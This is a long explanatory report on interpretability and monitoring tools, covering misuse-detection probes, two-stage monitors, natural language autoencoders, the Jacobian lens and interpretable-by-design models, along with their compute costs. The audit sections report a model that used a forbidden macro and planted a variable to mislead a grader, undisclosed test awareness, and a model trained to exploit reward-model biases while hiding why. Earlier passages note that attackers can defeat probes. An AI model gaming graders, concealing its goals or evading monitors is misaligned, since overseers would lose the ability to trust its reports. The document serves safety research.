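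None of the attackers had targeted these probes, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would resist someone trying to fool them. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which attackers defeated probes. Such attacks often need access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of a commercial product don't have.

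### What went wrong with long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 examples, almost all short prompts. Because Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens, the team tested the probes on long prompts with harmful requests placed among large amounts of ordinary code. The probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these requests.

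The averaging explains much of this failure. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up 1/9,000 of the average. An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but this may not be enough. If it weights each harmful token 148 times as heavily as an ordinary one, the request gets 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

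The team's MultiMax design uses the highest score of any single token instead, so harmless text can't dilute a high score. But one stray high score is enough to raise an alarm. If this happens for one harmless token in a million, a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance of a false alarm. Another new design computes an attention-weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. A short harmful passage still stands out, while a single stray score has less effect. The team selected this design for its later experiments.

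| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
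| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. Probes with a better design came close to the same overall error without any long training examples. The team also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The best of these also relied on taking the highest scores, and they did about as well as the selected probe.

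The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run as a monitor than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The small gap in their overall error is misleading because that measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which makes sense for a product where attacks are rare. The probe missed twice as many attacks as Flash when another model had rewritten them as stories, but on a set of known jailbreaks it missed 2.4%, compared with Flash's 8.7%.

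The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, though Kramár and colleagues don't say which design it uses. They report that their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Passing suspicious cases to a larger model

Because probes make too many errors to work alone, developers use them to decide which conversations a more accurate model should check. If the probe costs c₁ per conversation, the second model costs c₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f, then

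average cost = c₁ + f × c₂.

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, checking a billion tokens with the 8-billion-parameter monitor takes 8.9 H100-hours, which adds about 11% to the main model's compute. If a probe screens the traffic first and sends 5.5% of it to the monitor, the monitor needs only about half an H100-hour, or 0.6%. The probe's own compute is negligible, so halving the number of conversations it sends to the monitor would halve the total compute for monitoring. A more elaborate probe, such as one that reads every layer, therefore makes sense if it raises fewer false alarms.

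*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the 5.5% figure from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads all layers and screens every exchange. When its score is high enough, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines both scores. The system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version of its classifiers.

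Anthropic's final system used about 40 times less compute than the one it first tried, a single classifier that read both sides of a conversation. The probe accounts for only part of that reduction. A two-stage system made only of language models, together with newer models and better software, had already reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the first stage with a probe reduced it by another factor of eight.

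The final system was also at least as hard to break as the previous generation. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 tries over about 1,700 hours. The previous generation's rate was nearly four times as high, but a rate based on a single success is very uncertain. The comparison of errors is more informative. The probe's errors overlapped less with a language-model classifier's errors than two such classifiers' errors did with each other. Combining a probe with a classifier therefore caught more attacks than combining two classifiers, and took less compute.

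A two-stage system can miss an attack at either stage, because the second model checks only what the probe flags. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the second model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may only need to fool the weaker stage.

Google DeepMind's version uses two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends prompts with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues report the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure fits the reported cost better, unless the prompts sent to Flash were unusually short.

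Compute savings shrink as the second model checks more of the traffic. In one comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, a two-stage system matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor only when it sent 40% of cases to the second model. That reduces compute by a factor of 2.5, compared with about a million for a probe alone.

Two-stage monitoring has become routine at Anthropic. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes this arrangement for blocking cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic, and a language model helps decide what to do about anything the probe flags.

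### Detecting without explaining

A probe detects only the concepts that someone thought to label. If a developer has labelled requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks and trained a probe for each, neither probe will flag a kind of harm that nobody considered. McKenzie and colleagues list this among the main practical problems, since each concept needs its own training data.

Probes may also learn correlations the developer didn't want. One probe in the same study rated a question about taking a food delivery out through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but the rating changed to low-stakes when the team deleted the word "emergency". An attention probe can show which words raised its score, but this explains the probe's rating, not the main model's behaviour.

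High accuracy doesn't show that a monitor detects what it is meant to detect, or that acting on its predictions helps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors for AI agents, cites one monitor with an AUROC-type score of 0.998 that may not have been identifying malicious content at all. Another predicted outcomes well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but made agents less successful when people used its predictions to intervene. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, as we would expect if it partly detected the topic, although Anthropic compares what its probes pick up to Claude's "gut intuitions" about harm.

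Researchers need an intervention such as activation patching to check whether the model uses the direction a probe has found. A positive result still wouldn't show how earlier layers produced the signal or what later layers do with it. A company can block a request without knowing any of this, but someone investigating why a model complied with the request needs to know it.

### Did production budgets favour detection?

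Production budgets rule out most explanatory methods. By the earlier estimate, the attribution graph would take over two hours for a prompt that the model processes in about 0.04 seconds. No company could add such a delay to every reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that even a 23% overhead made the earlier classifiers less practical to deploy. Probes might therefore seem to have become standard because companies chose to detect problems with little compute rather than use much more to explain them.

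The task was detection, because a company that wants to stop a dangerous answer needs a yes or no before the user reads it. An attribution graph wouldn't provide that even if it took no compute, because a person would still need hours to interpret it. The real alternative to a probe was a second language model reading the text, which doesn't explain the main model's computation either. Compute clearly influenced the choice between the two, but both were detectors. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether access to activations offers anything beyond savings in compute, though Anthropic's finding that probes and classifiers make different errors suggests that it does.

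Compute wasn't the only factor in the choice of detection methods either. Probes alone would take less compute, but Anthropic still uses a language model to check suspicious exchanges, and Google DeepMind got its lowest error with the same approach.

The reply is mostly convincing, but budgets may still have an indirect effect. Once a company has built software that passes activations to probes, and has labelled data to train them, adding another probe takes little work. Explaining a model's behaviour doesn't get easier in the same way, so engineers could keep choosing detection even for problems where an explanation would help. For example, McKenzie and colleagues don't know why their probes did worse than almost every language model on the posts about mental health. A developer with the same problem would probably collect a few dozen labelled posts and retrain the probe, which might fix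 the errors without anyone learning what caused them.

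## Turning activations into words

A probe suits a company that knows which requests it wants to catch. Someone investigating a strange answer usually doesn't know what to look for, and needs a description of whatever an activation contains. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that produce such descriptions. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), from May, consists of two language models that both have to be trained. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), from July, needs only one matrix per layer, which outsiders can compute in hours. Because the same company built both tools for similar work, comparing them is a fairly good test of whether compute determines which methods spread.

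### Training a model to describe activations

The design comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first model, the verbaliser, has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token, which the software replaces with the activation itself. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, consists of the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It gets only the description, and has to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises

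loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

A sparse autoencoder minimises a similar error, but passes the information through a few active latents instead of a piece of text.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients do not pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

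The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Both therefore start as copies of the target and first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. For each summary, Opus was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. After this stage the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

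The team checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing got worse during training because nothing rewarded good writing.

### What an NLA costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list expense among the method's limitations. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Those 576 H100-hours would cost about $1,700 at $3 an hour, which many university groups could afford, though this excludes the supervised stage. The team warns that training may be "prohibitively compute- and time-intensive at frontier scale". At any scale, further gains take more and more training, because the variance explained grows only with the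 logarithm of the number of training steps.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser is as large as the target and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript takes roughly 500 times as much compute as running the target over it once. The team finds this impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A transcript of that length would yield five million tokens of description, which an AI agent could search but no person would read. The compute required also rules out describing every token during a training run, where probes and SAEs might still be practical.

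### NLAs in Anthropic's audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions included references to Russian even at points in the prompt before the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they found such examples. This finding is probably the best evidence for the method, because the faulty data can be confirmed without trusting the NLA.

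In another case from the same audit, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph also showed an early calculation of the answer. The team suggests generally using an NLA to form a hypothesis, then testing it with other methods, which may take more resources.

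During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, one task forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable reading "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The model's output contained no mention of this trick.

Anthropic also wanted to know how often models recognise tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, 4% of ordinary coding sessions showed awareness. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting prompts to seem more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But on an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA descriptions indicated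 less awareness than the model openly expressed. The rates can be compared with each other, but they don't measure how often the model believes it is being tested.

The system card for Opus 4.6 mentions activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features, but not NLAs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer a researcher's question about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Anthropic may have used the term to mean its NLA, because the tool that returned NLA descriptions in its later auditing software was still named "activation-oracle tool".

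Oracles are convenient when the auditor knows what to ask, but the question can suggest the answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can guess from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed scores by about 10%. They also found that a simpler preparation, training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked as well as NLA training and took less compute. The extra compute for NLA training is therefore hard to justify if the aim is only to build an oracle.

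### Finding a planted goal

The team also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal, from the earlier auditing experiment that used SAEs. Its creators had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which grade answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. The agent succeeded if it found that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

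Agents with an NLA could succeed by talking to the model and reading the NLA's descriptions, without access to the model's training data. In earlier work, agents with SAEs had succeeded only when the SAE's training data included the invented documents. The new comparison used an SAE trained on generic text, which did not reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

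The advantage was narrower than this suggests. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents with NLAs also didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. The team had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it.

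The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA described activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had already found a latent for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the position Anthropic used for its main evaluations, never mentioned reward models. An auditor without that earlier research might have to train NLAs for several layers, using more compute for each one.

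### When the descriptions are wrong

NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean history, one description referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage never named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many claims in the descriptions against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training compute doesn't seem to fix the problem.

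These checks work only for claims about the text. They can't confirm that a model "suspects" it is being tested. The verbaliser is also a language model and may add things the activation doesn't contain, which a probe is much less able to do. Editing the descriptions gives some causal evidence. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then changed its planned rhyme about half the time.

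### The Jacobian lens

Researchers already had a much simpler way to get words from an activation. At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. It needs no preparation and works quite well in late layers. In earlier layers, the model represents the same content along different directions, so the logit lens tends to return fragments.

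In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) correct for this with gradients. Suppose someone slightly changes the activation h at layer ℓ and token t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, and each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of h. The J-lens uses the average

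J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

taken over many prompts, tokens t and tokens t′ from t onwards. The scores for an activation are then

scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging removes the particular use that one prompt makes of a concept, and leaves the words that the activation generally disposes the model to say.

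The later tokens are important. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) at Anthropic's request, notes that versions limited to the current token do only slightly better than the logit lens. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" is unlikely to come right after his name but likely to appear later. Another alternative, the tuned lens, fits a matrix for each layer to predict the model's output. It tends to jump to the final answer and skip the intermediate steps that investigators usually want to see.

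In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The J-lens gave "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven" in successive layers, and none of these words appeared in the output. In another test, they told the model to think of a sport, and the lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Anthropic also reports in its plain-language summary that the lens gave "ERROR" while Claude read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned.

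The 25 or so words active in the lens at one time account for at most 10% of an activation's variance, while an NLA's description accounts for 60–80%. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this small part is what the model can report and reason with, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with conscious access. They split the activation patterns for various concepts into a part the lens could express, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping in the first part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. The lens's low coverage is therefore less of a problem than it sounds, at least for concepts the model might put into words.

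The lens also has more serious limitations. It can output only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Routine computations can bypass the part of the activation that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might do the same. Their extension to longer phrases requires training two more models, which uses most of the compute that the lens saves.

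### Under two H100-hours

One backward pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once, so each prompt needs as many passes as an activation has numbers, a count that engineers call d_model. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but the lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10. Nanda accordingly puts the cost at 10 × d_model backward passes. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a d_model of 8,192, that means 81,920 passes over 128 tokens each, or about 10.5 million tokens. At four FLOPs per parameter per token,

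10.5 × 10^6 × 4 × 7 × 10^10 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOPs,

or about 1.6 H100-hours. At $3 an hour, the lens costs $5. Software that skips the unneeded parameter gradients could halve this, while using all 1,000 prompts would raise it to about 160 H100-hours.

Real runs are less efficient. Nanda's team fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, in about an hour on eight H200 chips, using four prompts. By the same rule, one H100 should need less than ten minutes, even if the model's activations have 8,192 numbers, so the run took at least about 50 times the predicted GPU-hours. If fitting the 70-billion-parameter model's lens were equally inefficient, it would take about 80 H100-hours, still less than the estimate for a single SAE dictionary on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B.

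The next table compares the two methods on Gemma 3 27B, which has a d_model of 5,376. Anthropic measured the NLA's training time, and the other figures are estimates.

| Tool | H100-hours to build | FLOPs to read one activation |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | 576, plus the supervised stage | 2.7 × 10^13 |
| J-lens from 1,000 prompts | about 41 | 2.9 × 10^9 |
| J-lens from 10 prompts | about 0.4 | 2.9 × 10^9 |

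Running the model itself takes 5.4 × 10^10 FLOPs per token, so one J-lens reading adds about 5%. Most of that overhead comes from scoring the whole vocabulary, which a monitor can avoid by watching a fixed list of words. For the 70-billion-parameter model, watching 1,000 words at five layers would add less than 0.1%. The chip also needs time to start each extra operation. In measurements on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, this was the main reason that watching even 100 words slowed text generation by about 1.2%. That overhead is still small enough for live use, while an NLA's is far too large.

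### The same audit with both tools

Gurnee and colleagues compared the tools by giving them to an AI investigator. It received six transcripts from Opus 4.6, including the Russian reply and the rigged calculator, and had to judge 18 claims about what had happened inside the model. Another model scored its answers and evidence out of ten. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA on four of the six transcripts, and modestly better overall with the J-lens than with an SAE.

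The J-lens did much worse on the other two. In the Russian case it scored 6.0 against the NLA's 9.9, because no Russian words appeared in its readings before "vodka". In the other case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model answered 42. The lens gave words such as "reward" and "contestant", but a list of words, unlike a sentence, can't show who is rewarding whom for what. The investigator found the words suggestive but inconclusive, and the lens scored 4.5 against the NLA's 10.0.

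The comparison is biased towards the NLA because the answer key came largely from NLA findings, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. In the Russian case, however, the faulty training data is an independent reason to think the NLA had found something real. The extra compute seems to provide detail that sometimes matters, though six transcripts are too few to tell how often.

### Replications outside Anthropic

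Nanda was convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He was less sure of the practical benefits. He expected the lens to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, with many false positives, and doubted that it could confirm them. He thought that with some further work it could become a standard tool for auditors alongside SAEs and NLAs, "with the benefit of being easier to make". He planned to replicate it for audits of Gemini.

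He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had already tried it on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. A coding agent implemented it fairly well from the paper alone. Tests with multilingual prompts and typing errors worked, but the effects on the model's reports of its own thoughts were weak. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was weaker. On questions that needed two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate one, so these tests gave no clear evidence of a hidden step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The team also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readings for ambiguous sentences. Suppressing them made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes.

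A trial on GPT-2 Medium gives little evidence about whether the J-lens finds intermediate steps in small models, because it tested how well the lens predicts the model's next token, which the lens isn't meant to do. The J-lens predicted the token less well than the logit lens did, and needed a correction to catch up. Gurnee and colleagues found the same on Claude, where the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the output through most of the layers. They consider this a strength, because a good prediction of the output can hide the steps that led to it.

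Other people began sharing finished lenses. *jspace-lenses*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has them for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *jspace-lenses* reduced the computation by pushing random combinations of the final activation's numbers back through the model instead of one number at a time. For the Llama model, it used 32 combinations per prompt instead of 4,096 separate passes, which made 1,000 prompts feasible. Another Hugging Face page, *J-Space*, has a small worked example on an open model. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts attribution graphs, also offers J-lens readings for open models.

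### Which tool auditors use

Anthropic's system cards give only indirect evidence of which methods its audits use. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said they planned to include NLA checks for unspoken test awareness in future audits. Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 announced new, more detailed measurements of such awareness, which fits the plan, but the card's summary does not name a method. The cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September both place white-box analyses under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so the company now uses this work partly to judge whether it can trust its behavioural tests. Neither card's summary mentions NLAs or the J-lens, and there is no public sign that either method has replaced the other.

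So far the pattern mostly fits the hypothesis that compute budgets shape which methods become standard. Anthropic, a rich laboratory, used NLAs in its audits even though they take a lot of compute to train, and people with much less compute quickly rebuilt the J-lens, which needs far less. But Anthropic also released training code and finished NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can use those without training their own. The J-lens also had advantages unrelated to compute. It came with a claim about consciousness, which attracts attention, and a coding agent could build it from the paper.

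Low compute requirements alone don't explain the J-lens's adoption, because the logit lens needs even less compute and, by Gurnee and colleagues' own account, captures much of the same content. Google had the resources to train NLAs, but Nanda tried the J-lens on Gemini because he thought it looked useful enough to justify the modest effort of building one. A better test will come as new open models appear and Anthropic's released NLAs go out of date. If outsiders keep fitting lenses to the new models but nobody trains NLAs for them, the most likely reason will be the compute that training requires.

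## Models trained to be interpretable from the start

The methods so far all analyse models trained only to perform well. A developer can also change the training so that the finished model is easier to understand, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. OpenAI has tried this by forcing almost all of a model's weights (the parameters that connect its parts) to zero. Guide Labs, a small company, has tried splitting each prediction into contributions from named concepts. OpenAI's approach explains far more of the model's computation than Guide Labs' does, but it needs vastly more compute.

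### Paying once instead of twice

A laboratory that wants to understand an ordinary model pays to train it, then pays again to take it apart. Suppose training takes C units of compute, decomposing the model takes r × C, and answering users over the model's lifetime takes s × C. A model that is interpretable by design needs no decomposition, but may need m times as much compute for the same quality, both in training and in use. It saves compute overall if

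(m − 1)(1 + s) < r.

Templeton and colleagues expect a complete decomposition of a trained model to take more compute than training it did, which puts the ratio r above 1. If serving takes as much compute as training, a model trained to be interpretable could then use 1.5 or more times the compute of an ordinary model (the multiple m) without exceeding the total for training, serving and decomposing the ordinary one. But few people need a complete decomposition. With r at 0.15, roughly the figure for the Gemma Scope suite, m could be at most 1.075.

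The other argument for training models to be interpretable is about faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for structure that the model was never trained to have. Two training runs can also produce equally accurate models whose explanations contradict each other. If the developer fixes a list of concepts before training, every run at least uses the same list.

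### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every entry of the running total that the layers share, so it is hard to say what any one neuron contributes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with no limit on the number of nonzero weights, then tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

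The models learned from Python code that GPT-4 models had written. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. Freezing only the circuit ruined performance, so the model depended on it.

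The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long enough nested list should make the model close it with the wrong number of brackets, and it did. Such lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than most circuits have, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure that nobody had seen.

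Each of the three circuits the team studied by hand still took a researcher about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

### Between 100 and 1,000 times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Multiplications by zero could in principle be skipped, but an H100 is fastest when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers. Its specialised cores, which multiply these blocks, perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights don't fill a block, so the specialised cores spend most of their time multiplying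 by zero.

Of the methods covered here, training models to be interpretable from the start most closely matches Hooker's hardware lottery. Better chips would not fully solve the problem because, as Gao and colleagues point out, sending individual weights to where they are needed takes up chip space that could otherwise be used for arithmetic.

Software that skipped the zeros would also help less in training than in use. Choosing which zeroed weights to restore during training requires gradients for all the weights, and computing these still means multiplying two full matrices. This step takes two of the six FLOPs per parameter per token, so skipping all the other arithmetic would reduce training compute by at most a factor of three, unless researchers find a good approximation for this step.

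Gao and colleagues would like to build weight-sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs to train. Training with 100 to 1,000 times that compute would take 17 million to 170 million H100-hours, or $50 million to $500 million at $3 an hour. Better data and training methods since 2020 would lower these figures. The team also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They consider weight-sparse models unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

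Gao and colleagues also trained a weight-sparse model as a companion to an existing one, with small networks called bridges translating activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the "quote type" activation in the sparse model and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. This method works on models that already exist, but training the companion takes additional compute. To limit that, they suggest training it only on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

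### Adding a concept module

Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, builds on an older design called a concept bottleneck, in which a network first predicts concepts that people have defined and then bases its answer on them. Madsen and colleagues put a concept module between the last layer of a transformer and the matrix that scores the vocabulary. The module splits the final activation h into three parts:

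h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for 33,732 known concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model finds for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The scoring step is linear, so the score of any word y splits exactly as well:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y,

where W_y is the row of the scoring matrix for that word. Each concept's share of the score comes straight from the forward pass, with no patching and no gradients.

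To label the known concepts, a language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into a library of concepts, and a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. Assuming two FLOPs per parameter per token, the labelling took about 1,000 H100-hours, or 2% of Steerling-8B's training compute. During training, extra loss terms train the module to detect the labelled concepts and keep the known and unknown parts separate. The software also randomly drops ε to reduce the model's reliance on it.

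### Does the penalty grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the module, using both an autoregressive backbone, which predicts the next token, and a diffusion backbone, which fills in hidden tokens. At each of four compute budgets, they trained models of four to six sizes and fitted a curve to find the lowest achievable loss. They then fitted that loss as a power of compute, C^−α. If the module's penalty grew with scale, α would be smaller for models with it.

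| Backbone | α without the module | α with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

α was slightly larger with the module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes at most a fixed penalty on each backbone, but they don't claim that concept models will eventually overtake ordinary ones. The library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This probably makes the small concept models look worse than they should, and their improvement with scale look faster than it is.

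In their summary, Madsen and colleagues describe the experiment as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for the concept models run from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72 nats, reasonably close to the 2.61 predicted from the small concept models. Measuring the penalty, however, would require comparing it with a model of the same size trained in the same way without the module.

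A small increase in loss can take a lot of compute to offset. With α at 0.060, making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 1.18 times as much compute (1.01^(1/0.060)), and making up for 5% takes about 2.3 times as much. A developer would need to know how much extra compute is required before deciding whether the penalty was small.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. The other models had different training data and, by Madsen and colleagues' count, used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to the module. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on another set of tests and Llama 3 8B averaged 55.4%.

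### What the interpretability scores measure

Madsen and colleagues also report that their models became more interpretable with scale, based on four scores that all improved with compute on both backbones. Each score is a useful but incomplete measure of interpretability.

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the module detects the labelled concepts in new text | Other information carried by the same concept |
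| Independence loss | Linear overlap between known and unknown concepts | More complicated kinds of overlap |
| Concept contribution | The share of a word's score that comes from concepts and not from ε | How much of that comes from named concepts |
| Known concept alignment | Whether the words a concept promotes fit its name, as judged by a language model | Whether the concept also responds to something else |

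Concept contribution is the easiest measure to misread. It is the share of a word's score that comes from known and unknown concepts, calculated from the size of each part and ignoring its sign. If the known concepts contribute +5, the unknown ones −5 and the remainder +1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the remainder accounts for the whole net score. Steerling-8B's concept contribution averaged 87.6% before instruction training.

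The scores also don't show whether people can control the model through its concepts. Late in pretraining, when most of the scores looked good, the team could not activate about a third of the concepts it tried to strengthen, however strongly it intervened. The team had to add separate training for steering, and steering then improved.

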